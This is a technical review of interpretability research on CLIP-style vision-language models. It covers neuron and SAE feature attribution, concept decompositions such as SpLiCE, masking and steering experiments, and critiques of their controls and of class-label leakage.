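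When several neurons do the same job, removing one may have little effect on the label, even if no other part of the network changes its output. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy in larger vision-language models, among the attention heads that push a model towards an answer from prior knowledge when the image conflicts with it. Removing all 21 of these heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, removing any one head was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The number of parts that share a job can therefore differ a lot between models, and a test that removes one part at a time will find far less in some models than in others.

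### Routes that the calculation misses

The second-order effect keeps the attention weights fixed at their values on the original image. But a neuron can change those weights by altering a token so that later heads give it more or less attention. For example, a neuron that made the heads give the background almost no attention could strongly influence the label but have a second-order effect near zero. Gandelsman and colleagues left this kind of influence for future work.

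They also left out the effects of neurons on one another. For example, they suggest that a neuron that writes towards "dog" might stay inactive when another writes towards "frog", and adding up the neurons' separate effects cannot reveal this. The formula also counts only routes through a single head, so it misses information that passes through two heads in turn or through a head and then another neuron. Neurons in early layers have more of these longer routes, so they could be important despite their small second-order effects. For the same reason, the concentration in layers 8 to 10 partly reflects which routes the formula includes.

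One way to follow neurons through later MLPs is to replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate MLPs and are easier to trace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes this for ViT-B/32. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which write to all later layers as well as their own, so each layer's contribution to each later one is explicit. This approach also works best for the last part of the encoder, since accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced the late layers but fell when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

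### Describing a neuron in words

Since a neuron's direction r_n lies in the same space as the text embeddings, researchers can write it as a weighted sum of texts:

r_n ≈ γ_1 t_1 + γ_2 t_2 + … + γ_m t_m

Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the text that best matches the direction and calculates its best weight, then repeatedly adds the text that best matches what is left, readjusting all the weights each time. The weights can be negative. The candidate texts were either the most common English words (10,000 or 30,000 of them) or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes.

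To test the descriptions, the researchers replaced every neuron's direction in a layer with its sum of texts and measured accuracy. With few texts, full descriptions worked better than single words, but the gap disappeared as the number of texts grew. They needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to the original accuracy, so what a word or two leaves out of a neuron's direction evidently isn't just noise. And 128 is a large number for a 512-dimensional space, where 512 independent texts could reproduce any direction exactly, even a meaningless one. The first few texts are therefore only a partial guide to what the neuron writes.

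The first few words are often informative. The top words for neuron 4 in layer 9 were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", all of which fit winter. Neuron 2914 in the same layer had "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats. This neuron is polysemantic, and its sum of texts shows that it adds to the similarity with both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Much of its effect therefore cancels in the margin between those two labels, but it could help either of them beat "poodle". It may also add unwanted support for "yacht" when the photograph shows a convertible.

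The same texts can describe a single image. Gandelsman and colleagues took the layer-9 neurons with unusually large effects on an image and added up the words in their descriptions, weighting each word by the size of its neuron's effect. The top words fit the objects in the pictures, and each image's top word came from only one or two neurons. Between 29 and 59 neurons counted as active on each example image, but this count is weak evidence of how many the label needs, because the researchers set the threshold so that about 2% of effects would pass.

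### Explaining the finished embedding

Other methods ignore the encoder's layers and describe the final embedding in terms of named concepts. This gives a readable description of one image or label, but it can't identify the neurons responsible, so an engineer can't use it to decide what to switch off inside the model.

The best-known method is SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built on a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. It looks for weights w that make the weighted sum of concept embeddings C w close to the image embedding z, by minimising

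‖C w − z‖² + 2λ Σ_j w_j

with no negative weights allowed. The second term keeps most weights at zero, and images typically end up with 5 to 20 concepts. Because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, the method first subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average concept embedding from each concept.

SpLiCE assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two photographs on one blank canvas. The best mixture of the photographs' separate embeddings gave each a weight of slightly under half, and its cosine similarity to the canvas's true embedding was about 0.76. The assumption is roughly right, but the mixture misses a good deal of the true embedding.

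The rewritten embeddings kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but they were often no closer to the originals than sums of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information has no meaning to people. Some of it must matter, though, because accuracy on ImageNet was lower until they added the class names to the vocabulary. Many of those names are animal species that one or two common words cannot describe.

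They also edited the concepts. On photographs of celebrities, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender went from 97% to 96%. The label "glasses" therefore depended heavily on these two concepts, at least in the rewritten embedding. Many listed concepts, though, only describe the scene. The concepts for monarch butterflies included "lilac flowers" because nearly half of ImageNet's validation photographs of the butterflies contain purple flowers. It takes a separate calculation to find out whether the flowers help the label "monarch butterfly" win.

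Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, made that calculation part of the explanation. Their method multiplies both the image embedding and each class embedding by the same matrix A, with one column per concept. The class score is then a sum over concepts,

score = Σ_j (x A)_j · (t A)_j

so each concept's share of the score is known exactly. A starts out as the text embeddings of several thousand concepts. Training then balances two aims, keeping A close to those embeddings and making the new scores give the same probabilities as CLIP's own.

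The table shows how well the method kept CLIP's accuracy with the RN50 encoder. The figures combine accuracy on the classes used to train A and the classes held out.

| Images | CLIP | Ozdemir and colleagues | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.0% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

SpLiCE does much worse here than in Bhalla and colleagues' own tests, which used a different encoder. Ozdemir and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and a vocabulary of common words is a particularly bad fit for bird species. Ozdemir and colleagues' method takes 5.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 339 for SpLiCE, because it needs one matrix multiplication, while SpLiCE solves a new problem for every image. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) presents another method that beats SpLiCE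 on both accuracy and closeness to the original embeddings.

The explanations are faithful by construction to the new scores, as Ozdemir and colleagues say, but CLIP's own label comes from x·t. On ImageNet, the two differ often enough to make the new scores five points less accurate. Each explanation lists the ten concepts with the largest shares out of thousands, and some of those ten aren't in the picture. For a photograph labelled "sea", they included a hammock, which is related more to the word "sea" than to the image. Putting a hundred times more weight on reproducing CLIP's probabilities during training brought the scores within 0.1 points of CLIP's accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, but it made this problem worse, with unrelated concepts appearing among the top ten.

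## Removing features, or keeping only a few

A calculation predicts how much a feature adds to the margin. A researcher can test what CLIP does without the feature by changing the activations inside the encoder, running the remaining layers, and checking the resulting label. Removing a few features tests whether the label depends on them, and keeping only those few tests whether they are enough to produce it. Both results depend on how the researcher picks the features, and one common method gives CLIP part of the answer.

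### One list of features per class

Lim and colleagues ran both tests with an SAE that they call PatchSAE. They trained it on ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into 196 patches, and applied it to the class token and all the patch tokens after the 11th of the encoder's 12 layers. They then listed features for each class in three steps:

1. Run the class's training images through CLIP and the SAE, and count a feature as active on a token if its activation exceeds 0.2.
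2. For each feature, count the active tokens in every image and add up the counts across the class.
3. Take the k features with the highest totals.

These totals favour features that cover a lot of the picture. Suppose grass covers 100 patches in half of the photographs of cows, while a cow's face covers 10 patches in all of them. The grass feature averages 50 patches per photograph and the face feature 10, so grass ranks higher. The ranking also doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires or which label it supports.

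For each test image, an "on" mask keeps only the k listed features, and an "off" mask removes only those. The SAE then rebuilds every token from the remaining features, and the rebuilt tokens replace the originals as input to the last layer. Because only one layer is left to run, self-repair can do little to compensate for the change.

ImageNet accuracy was 64.82% with every feature on, about three points below plain CLIP's, and 0.1% with every feature off. Turning off every feature makes every token the same constant vector, so every image gets the same label, which is right for one class in a thousand. Between these extremes, accuracy fell as the off mask removed more of a class's top features and rose as the on mask kept more of them.

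Lim and colleagues compared these results with two controls, one using the same number of features chosen at random and the other using the features most often active across the whole dataset. Neither control changed accuracy much until the number of features was large.

The random control is weaker than it looks because, on average, only about 149 of the 49,152 features are active on a token. Removing 1,000 random features therefore removes only about three active ones per token, which would have little effect on almost any network. Drawing the random features from those active on the image would make a harder test. The dataset-wide control is better because its features are active. Removing them probably did little because a feature that is active on every class tends to raise all the similarities together, without changing the margins between them.

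### When the mask gives away the class

Lim and colleagues do not state which class's feature list they used for each test image. But they had to choose the mask before CLIP labelled the image, and they describe the important features as those often active on images "with the same ground-truth class". They therefore almost certainly used the list for the image's true class, which gives CLIP some help in the keep-only test.

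Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. The cat feature has an activation of 3 and the dog feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation moves the margin by 0.01 towards that feature's animal. The margin of "cat" over "dog" is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, so CLIP chooses "cat". If the dataset labels the photograph "dog", the on mask keeps the dog feature and removes the cat feature. The margin becomes −0.02 and CLIP chooses "dog", which counts as correct. If the dataset labels it "cat", the mask keeps the cat feature instead, and CLIP is again correct. On many such photographs, half labelled "cat" and half "dog", plain CLIP would score 50% and the masked version 100%.

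With the mask on, a photograph of a dog gets the right label only if the dog feature fires at least a little and its direction points toward the text "dog". A high score in the keep-only test therefore shows that the features common in a class point toward the right class name. It doesn't show that they would outweigh the features of other classes also active in the photograph, because the mask has switched most of those off.

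Using the true class is less of a problem in the removal test. When CLIP labels a photograph correctly, the true class is the label it gave, so the off mask removes features that usually go with that label. Photographs that CLIP labels wrongly count as errors without the mask, and usually with it too. The fall in accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence that correct labels depend on some of the listed features.

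Neither control can reveal the leak, because a random or dataset-wide list is the same for every class and carries no information about the right answer. For each image, a better control would use the list of a wrong class, such as CLIP's second choice. If CLIP then often switched to that wrong class, the keep-only score would reflect the mask more than the photograph.

### Fifty features that beat the whole model

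The same problem probably affects a newer test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, wanted an SAE that decides for itself how many features an activation needs. Their version, Sparsemax SAE, gives each feature a score z_j according to how well it matches the activation, and converts the scores into activations with

f_j = max(z_j − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the value that makes the feature activations sum to one. Scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.4 and feature activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first score is 2.0, the threshold rises to 1.0 and only the first feature stays active. An input that matches one feature much better than the others therefore uses few features, and one that matches several about equally uses more. On ImageNet, the average number of active features was 24.

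Wang and colleagues judged the quality of the features by following Lim and colleagues' procedure on the same layer of the same model, with the same number of features. They kept only the 1, 5, 10 or 50 features most often active in each class. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three kinds of SAE. Plain CLIP scored 67.3% in this test. The SAE with an L1 penalty is the type Lim and colleagues used, but with a heavier penalty.

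| SAE | 1 feature | 5 | 10 | 50 | All 49,152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 3.1% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| Top-k (k = 32) | 3.4% | 8.3% | 32.6% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Sparsemax | 10.9% | 33.5% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

The low scores are more informative than the high ones because the leak should raise accuracy. Even so, keeping ten features per class preserved well under half of the full L1 SAE's accuracy and about two thirds of the full Sparsemax SAE's. Ten features chosen by how often they fire are therefore not enough for many ImageNet photographs. Choosing the ten by another criterion, or separately for each photograph, might do better.

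In the top-k row, keeping 50 features gave better accuracy than keeping all of them. The same happened with that SAE on 10 of the 11 datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute results like this to denoising. In their account, the most frequent features capture the clear patterns, and the rest mostly add noise.

On two datasets, the Sparsemax SAE with a few features beat plain CLIP. The next table shows these two datasets and three of the others.

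| Images | Plain CLIP | 1 feature | 10 | 50 | All 49,152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 44.8% | 34.8% | 47.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 38.6% | 19.3% | 34.1% | 47.8% | 32.4% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 66.3% | 15.9% | 48.5% | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Car models | 32.0% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 13.2% | 27.2% |
| Aircraft models | 23.1% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 19.5% |

Either denoising or the leak could explain the gains on DTD and EuroSAT. With every feature on, the SAE did worse than plain CLIP on both datasets, so the gains appeared only when the class lists were used. An on mask removes most of the features that support other classes, which helps the true class whether or not those features are noise.

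When the mask keeps only one feature, the rebuilt tokens differ only in how much of that feature they contain, so the last layer receives much the same input whenever the feature fires on an image of the class. The image itself may therefore matter little, and the score mostly measures how many classes have a top feature that leads to the right class name. For textures, keeping one feature gave 34.8% accuracy, about three quarters of what plain CLIP achieved with the whole image.

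On cars and aircraft, keeping only 50 features reduced accuracy to less than half of plain CLIP's. The features most often active on photographs of one car model probably represent wheels, bodywork and roads, which also appear in photographs of every other model. The lists would then be nearly the same for all classes, so they would leak little about the class but also omit the details that distinguish one model from another.

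Some of the baselines also look doubtful. Plain CLIP scored only 32.4% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, while Lim and colleagues measured more than 92% on each half of its classes. Choosing among half as many classes is easier, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about 60 points.

A similar leak affects research on defending CLIP against manipulated images. An attacker changes an image's pixels to push the model away from the true label, so the change itself carries information about that label. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that defences which correct CLIP's internal features can use this information, even on images that CLIP had mislabelled before the attack. Their measured accuracy under attack could therefore exceed CLIP's accuracy on clean images, which would not happen in a correctly scored test. To prevent this, the paper proposes attacking only the images that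 CLIP labels correctly and leaving the mislabelled ones unchanged.

The equivalent for masks would be to apply them only to images that CLIP labels correctly. The score would then be the share of those labels that stay correct, which could not exceed plain CLIP's score. The mask would still switch off the features of rival classes, so the test with wrong-class lists would still be needed.

### Scoring features for one image

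A list of features made for a whole class may omit some that matter in a particular photograph. In one of Lim and colleagues' examples, two pictures of hens both activated a hen feature, but a feature for yellow and a feature for netting were each active in only one of them. If the netting caused CLIP to mislabel one of these pictures, the list for "hen" might not include the netting feature.

Dreyer and colleagues rank the features separately for each image. Their attribution score estimates how much an image's similarity to a class text would fall if one SAE feature's activation became zero. They apply it to the class token after the last layer, so no later layer can make up for the loss. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the image embedding before scaling is

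u = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m + (the offset and the reconstruction error)

where a_j is the activation of feature j and v_j is its direction after the projection P. For a class text t of length one, the similarity is y = u·t / ‖u‖. Changing a_j changes both the top and the bottom of this fraction, and the derivative has one term for each:

∂y/∂a_j = (v_j·t) / ‖u‖ − y (v_j·u) / ‖u‖²

The score multiplies this slope by the activation, which estimates the effect of taking the activation all the way to zero. In terms of cosines, it is

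R_j ≈ a_j · (‖v_j‖ / ‖u‖) · [cos(v_j, t) − y · cos(v_j, u)]

Layer normalisation adds a similar scale factor, provided that its constant offset is small.

The first cosine in the brackets is the logit lens, a technique from language model research that shows which output a feature would produce if it made up the whole embedding. Its value for a given feature and class is therefore the same for every image, even one where the feature is inactive. The attribution score also accounts for how much of the embedding the feature makes up, and it subtracts a correction because a larger activation lengthens the embedding, which reduces the share of everything else.

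For example, suppose u has length 10 and a similarity of 0.25 to "cat", and a feature's direction has length 1, with a cosine of 0.20 with "cat" and 0.40 with u. The logit lens gives 0.20 regardless of the activation. With an activation of 1, the attribution score is 1 × 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.010. If the feature's cosine with "cat" were 0.08 instead, the score would be −0.002. The feature would lower the similarity even though it points towards "cat", because the rest of the embedding points towards "cat" more strongly.

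The estimate is good for small contributions but poor for large ones. In the first case, recomputing the similarity without the feature gives a true drop of 0.0115, close to the estimated 0.010. With an activation of 5, the estimate is 0.050 but the true drop is 0.087, because the slope changes as the feature is removed.

The correction matters less for labels than for similarities. In the difference between two class scores, it shrinks to the margin times cos(v_j, u), which is only 0.002 for a margin of 0.005 and a cosine of 0.40. So a feature's activation times the difference between its logit-lens values for the two labels is usually a good guide to whether it separates them.

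### Deleting and inserting features in order

Dreyer and colleagues checked their rankings on ImageNet test images by switching features off in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring the similarity after each step. A good ranking makes the similarity fall quickly, so a smaller area under this deletion curve is better. The insertion test starts with an embedding that has no features and adds them in order, so a larger area is better. The areas are in the same units as the similarity, multiplied by 100.

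Deleting features in random order gave areas of 25.3 and 25.7 in two versions of the test. The logit lens, which uses only a feature's direction, gave 20.0 in both. Rankings that combine a feature's direction with its activation, including activation times gradient, gave between 16.6 and 17.7. Taking into account how strongly each feature is active on the image therefore improves the ranking considerably.

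One of these rankings uses integrated gradients, which averages the slope over the path from zero to the full activation, so it should handle large activations better. It did about as well as the simpler scores in the deletion tests. In the insertion test it reached 23.1, compared with 10.0 for random order.

One version of the deletion test ranks features separately for each image, and the other ranks them by scores averaged over a set of images. For integrated gradients, the areas from the two versions differed by less than one point. This suggests that much the same features support a class across many photographs, which gives some support to class lists that rank features by their effect on the similarity rather than by how often they fire.

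An average similarity of about 0.17 instead of 0.26 is a big drop compared with the margins of 0.005 to 0.055 seen earlier, so a modest number of features evidently accounts for much of an image's similarity to its class text. But the curves track only that similarity, and the label may stay the same if the similarities to rival classes also fall. Deletion curves for the margin would show how many features must be removed to change the label.

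Attribution scores can also show when a photograph's label depends on a feature more than usual. Dreyer and colleagues calculate a feature's average score and standard deviation over a reference set, such as training images with known labels. They flag the feature on a new image if its score is more than three standard deviations above the average. They also look for features that have a high score but whose top images don't fit the expected concept. These searches don't require a list of suspected features, so they can find dependences nobody thought to test for.

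### The same features with different labels

The attribution formula includes the class text t, so the same activation can support a different label if the text embedding changes. Lim and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared CLIP with MaPLe, a method for adapting CLIP to a particular task. MaPLe adds a few extra tokens to the early layers of both encoders and learns them from a small number of labelled images per class. Because CLIP's own weights stay frozen, Lim and colleagues could use the same SAE on both models.

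They split the classes of each of 11 datasets into two halves, and MaPLe trained on the first half. For each class, they compared the features most often active in the two models. The table gives normalised counts per class and accuracy for the classes that MaPLe trained on. A feature counts as high in only one model if it is roughly among the top 50 there and outside the top 100 in the other.

| Images | High in both | Only in CLIP | Only in MaPLe | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
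|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Textures (DTD) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most frequent features hardly changed. CLIP already had features that could tell the flowers apart, but it did not connect them to the right names. With only each class's top two features kept, MaPLe labeled artichokes and sword lilies correctly, but CLIP did not.

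The leak is less of a concern here because both models got the same masks and therefore the same help. MaPLe did better than CLIP with the same number of features. The results depended on which model did the classifying, but changed little with which one supplied the activations for the lists.

MaPLe's gains carried over only weakly to the half of the classes it had not trained on. Accuracy on those classes rose by at most four points on seven of the 11 datasets and fell on the other four. It fell from 69.3% to 68.4% on flowers and from 62.4% to 55.8% on satellite images, the two datasets where MaPLe had gained most on the classes it trained on. This fits the idea that training tied existing features to particular class names. However, MaPLe alters both encoders, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new text embeddings from the effect of changes to the image encoder's last layer.

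An SAE trained on the original CLIP can also miss new features, since it can only reconstruct activations from the directions it has already learned. Anything MaPLe added outside those directions would end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues partly checked this by training a second SAE on a version of MaPLe adapted to ImageNet, and the masking results were similar. But adaptation raised ImageNet accuracy by only about four points, so there may have been few new features to find.

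EuroSAT was the clear exception. Lim and colleagues measured the correlation between feature activity in the two models for individual classes. It was 0.99 for the king protea, a flower, and 0.82 for the satellite class "herbaceous vegetation". In several satellite classes, features specific to the class became active only after adaptation and some irrelevant features stopped being active, while general features for aerial pictures stayed active throughout. Changing the class texts could help CLIP with flowers, because the right features are already active. It would help less with satellite images where the right features are inactive, and multiplying those features' activations would not help either, because they are zero.

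## Forcing a feature on and watching the label

A researcher can set a feature's activation to a high value, even on images where it is normally zero, and see which label CLIP gives. If forcing on a "dragon" feature makes CLIP label a photograph of a teapot "dragon", the feature can influence the label. How much we can infer from this about CLIP's ordinary labels depends on how large a change was needed. If the researcher changes the final image embedding directly, a short calculation gives the exact size of change at which the label flips.

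### The strength that flips a label

Suppose CLIP labels an image a, and a researcher adds α times a direction d to the image embedding x. The margin between a and a rival b becomes

(x + α d)·(t_a − t_b) = x·(t_a − t_b) − α d·(t_b − t_a)

The first term on the right is the original margin. If d points more towards b than towards a, the second term eats into it as α grows, and the margin reaches zero at

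α* = x·(t_a − t_b) / d·(t_b − t_a)

Scaling the new embedding back to length one leaves this threshold unchanged.

In the cat and dog example, the margin is 0.04. The direction d = (0, 1, 0) has a dot product of 0.2 with t_dog − t_cat, so α* = 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. At that strength the embedding is (0.7, 0.7, 0.51) and both classes score 0.98. Any stronger push changes the label to "dog". Along the third coordinate, the dot product is zero, so no push flips the label. Along the first, it is −0.2, so pushing increases the margin in favor of "cat".

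With more than two classes, the label can change more than once as α increases. Before rescaling, each class's score is a straight line in α with slope d·t_c. Suppose we add a class "wolf" with text embedding (0, 1, 0). Its score starts at 0.50 and rises by 1 per unit of α, compared with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". The label is "cat" up to α = 0.2, "dog" from 0.2 to 1.6, and "wolf" after that. A large enough α therefore produces the class whose text embedding has the largest dot product with d, which may differ from the label at smaller α.

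Almost any direction will change the label if the push is strong enough. Under a very strong push, the label stays the same only if d points towards its text embedding at least as much as towards every other class's. With a thousand classes, a random direction will rarely meet that condition. A changed label is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how strong a push it took.

### Changing the word or the ink

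Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, pushed CLIP's image embeddings in this way. They borrowed the Stroop test from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Their images showed ten colour words in each of ten inks. When the word and the ink disagreed, CLIP matched the image to the correct text about the word 97.8% of the time, but to the correct text about the ink only 20.0%.

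The researchers made a vector for each word and each ink colour by averaging the embeddings of all the images that shared it and keeping only the coordinates that responded consistently. To change red to blue, they subtracted the vector for red and added the vector for blue. They counted a success if the margin changed sign, meaning the new embedding was closer to the text for blue than to the text for red.

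Changing the word succeeded for every pair, and the new embedding was on average 0.0934 more similar to the target text than to the source text. Changing the ink colour succeeded for 33 of the 90 ordered pairs of colours (36.67%).

The lengths of the vectors explain part of the gap. The ink vectors had an average length of 2.99 and an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another, so subtracting one and adding another mostly cancels out, leaving a net change of length about 1.9. The word vectors had an average length of 6.36 and were less alike, so the net change was more than twice as long.

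Each change used a single strength, α = 1, so the success rate depends on both the length and the direction of the push. After the ink pushes, the target text was on average only 0.0017 behind the source text, and a somewhat stronger push might have flipped many more pairs. Teker and colleagues also think that their averages may have missed part of how CLIP represents colour. Success only required the target text to beat the source text, so some of the flipped embeddings could have been closest to a third colour.

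### Pushing inside the encoder

If the push comes at an earlier layer, the formula no longer gives the exact threshold, because the later layers process the changed tokens:

- After layer normalisation, a push in one direction shrinks everything else in the token.
- Later attention heads may give a pushed patch token more or less attention.
- Neurons in later layers may switch on or off, and some may oppose the push, as in the self-repair that follows ablation.

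Doubling the push on a feature may not double its effect. For a small push, a researcher can estimate the strength needed to change the label by dividing the margin by the rate at which it changes, but the estimate gets worse as the push grows. In practice, researchers try several strengths and check the output.

Layer normalisation also limits the effect of a push. Once the push is much larger than the rest of the token, the normalised token points almost entirely in the pushed direction, and pushing harder changes it very little.

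### Steering towards 5,000 words

Joseph and colleagues measured how well SAE features steer CLIP's zero-shot labels in ViT-B/32. They set one SAE feature to a fixed value on all the patches, ran the rest of the encoder, and calculated CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The steerability of feature f is the squared change in those probabilities, added up over the words v and averaged over N images:

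S_f = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_v [P̃_i(v) − P_i(v)]²

P_i(v) is the probability of word v for image i before steering, and P̃_i(v) is the probability afterwards.

The score is higher when steering concentrates the probability on fewer words. If steering splits all the probability equally among n words, and the original probabilities were small, the score is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. That is 1 for one word, 0.1 for ten, and 0.001 for a thousand.

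However, the original probabilities are not always small. Suppose CLIP gave 40% to one word, and steering spread that 40% thinly over thousands of others. The score would be at least 0.4² = 0.16, even though the feature had not steered CLIP toward any particular label. The feature would still count as steerable, because the researchers' threshold was a score above 0.10.

The researchers used a strength of 150 because larger values made no further difference. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100, including a "dragon" feature, were what the researchers call perfectly steerable, meaning that they sent all the probability to one word.

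An "apache" feature spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". A "tree" feature favoured only words for trees and got a similar score. The score doesn't measure whether the favoured words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally could score just as well.

Joseph and colleagues suggest also measuring how far each favoured word's embedding lies from the vocabulary's average, weighted by the word's probability. But this measures how unusual the words are, not how similar they are to one another. They justify it for a vocabulary spread evenly over a sphere, but in that case the average would be close to zero, every word would be about equally far from it, and every feature would score nearly the same. The average similarity between pairs of favoured words would measure similarity more directly.

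Most features failed the test. Some did almost nothing, and others spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. These features may have no real effect on CLIP's output, or they may work only together with other features. The vocabulary may also lack the right word for them. One feature's top words included "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", which suggests that it represents a clear idea that no single word on the list captured.

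Layer 11 is the last layer of ViT-B/32, and the top-k SAEs listed in the paper's appendix read the residual stream after each layer. If the SAE in this test did the same, only layer normalisation and the projection P remained between the push and the image embedding. At a strength of 150, the embedding would then retain little of the photograph, and the winning word would be the one the feature's direction points towards most, like "wolf" in the example above. Someone could work out that word from the feature's direction without using any images.

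A small preference can look like near-certainty in this test, because a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity gives odds of about 150 to 1. Forcing random directions on at the same strength would show how often such leads arise by chance.

### Do features steer better than neurons?

Joseph and colleagues also steered with the model's neurons, which in this comparison are the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. A quarter of the features in layer 11 reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. They concluded that features give much better control.

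But the SAE has 64 times as many features as there are neurons:

| Units | Number tried | Words reached | Words per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 12,000 | about 550 | 0.046 |
| Neurons | 192 | about 50 | 0.26 |

Per unit, the neurons reached nearly six times as many words as the SAE features. This comparison is a little unfair to the SAE, because the more units someone tries, the more often two of them lead to the same word. The SAE is clearly better for steering CLIP towards many different words, since it reached more in total. But the experiment doesn't show that an SAE feature is a better unit than a neuron. That would require the SAE features to reach more words than 12,000 other directions, such as random ones or combinations of a few neurons.

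CLIP's text embeddings also give a direction for every word. Pushing an image embedding far enough along a word's text embedding will make that word the label, because no other text embedding is as close to that direction. All 5,000 words can be reached this way without an SAE, so the 550 words show which concepts the SAE has a usable direction for, not how far CLIP's labels can be steered.

### A CLIP model with the features built in

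An SAE's reconstruction error makes the effect of forcing a feature harder to calculate. *Sparse CLIP*, from Meta, avoids this error by making the image embedding itself sparse. It trains new models from scratch with two main changes. It widens the final projection from 768 numbers to 55,296 and sets every negative number to zero. Training uses the ordinary contrastive loss, with no reconstruction and no sparsity penalty.

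On average, only 0.66% of the coordinates were active in one version and 0.47% in another, which is a few hundred per image. These versions reached 77.1% and 77.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while an ordinary model trained for comparison reached 78.0%. A few hundred features can therefore carry nearly all the information needed to label an image, at least in a model trained to work that way. OpenAI's CLIP may spread the same information over more features.

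In such a model, each coordinate j of the embedding is a feature, so forcing a feature on means increasing that coordinate. The flip threshold is the margin divided by t_b,j − t_a,j, the difference between the two class texts' values for that feature.

The steering experiment, however, measured written answers, not zero-shot labels. The researchers connected the sparse encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked for the main subject of all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, they zeroed the features that the true class name activated most in the text encoder, then set the top features of another, randomly chosen class to a fixed strength.

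The answers moved away from the true class and towards the new one, and changing more features moved them further from the true class. At high strengths, changing more features also made the model more likely to give abnormally long answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the steering had corrupted it. They settled on a strength of 2.0 and one or two features, which was enough to turn "dog" into "cat" in their example. These strengths can't be compared with 150, because the two models' activations have different scales.

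### Clear features that steer badly

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features that are easiest to understand also steer best. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a late layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 and gave each feature a name from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. A feature's interpretability score measures how closely its activations across many images match CLIP's similarity scores between those images and the feature's name.

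Steerability was measured by forcing the feature to 50 on every token while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word. The score is how similar in meaning that word is to the feature's name. Forcing on a "dishwasher" feature produced "Dishwasher", while a "file cabinet" feature produced "Fax". The table divides the features at the average of each score.

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
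|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that fewer than one feature in five is above average on both interpretability and steerability. That figure depends partly on the cut-offs. Lowering the steerability cut-off to the average score of CLIP's own neurons raised it to 29%. Comparing interpretable features with the rest is more informative. About 49% of the interpretable features steered well, compared with 41% of the others, so knowing that a feature has a clear meaning hardly helps to predict whether it can change the output.

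Their remedy, the concept-bottleneck SAE, deletes the features with the lowest combined scores, keeping about 30,000, and adds new units that each stand for a concept the user has named. These units are trained to match CLIP's zero-shot similarities. Another training objective encourages them to detect the same concepts in an activation after the SAE has rebuilt it.

With this SAE, average steerability in the white-image test rose from 0.203 to 0.250. Kulkarni and colleagues' breakdown shows that most of the gain came from deleting features. The features they kept averaged 0.252, and the new units averaged 0.219. They chose which features to keep partly by steerability, so the average was bound to rise. The new units are useful because they let a user add concepts that the original SAE missed. The original covered 72.8% of the 4,729 concepts on a list made for ImageNet.

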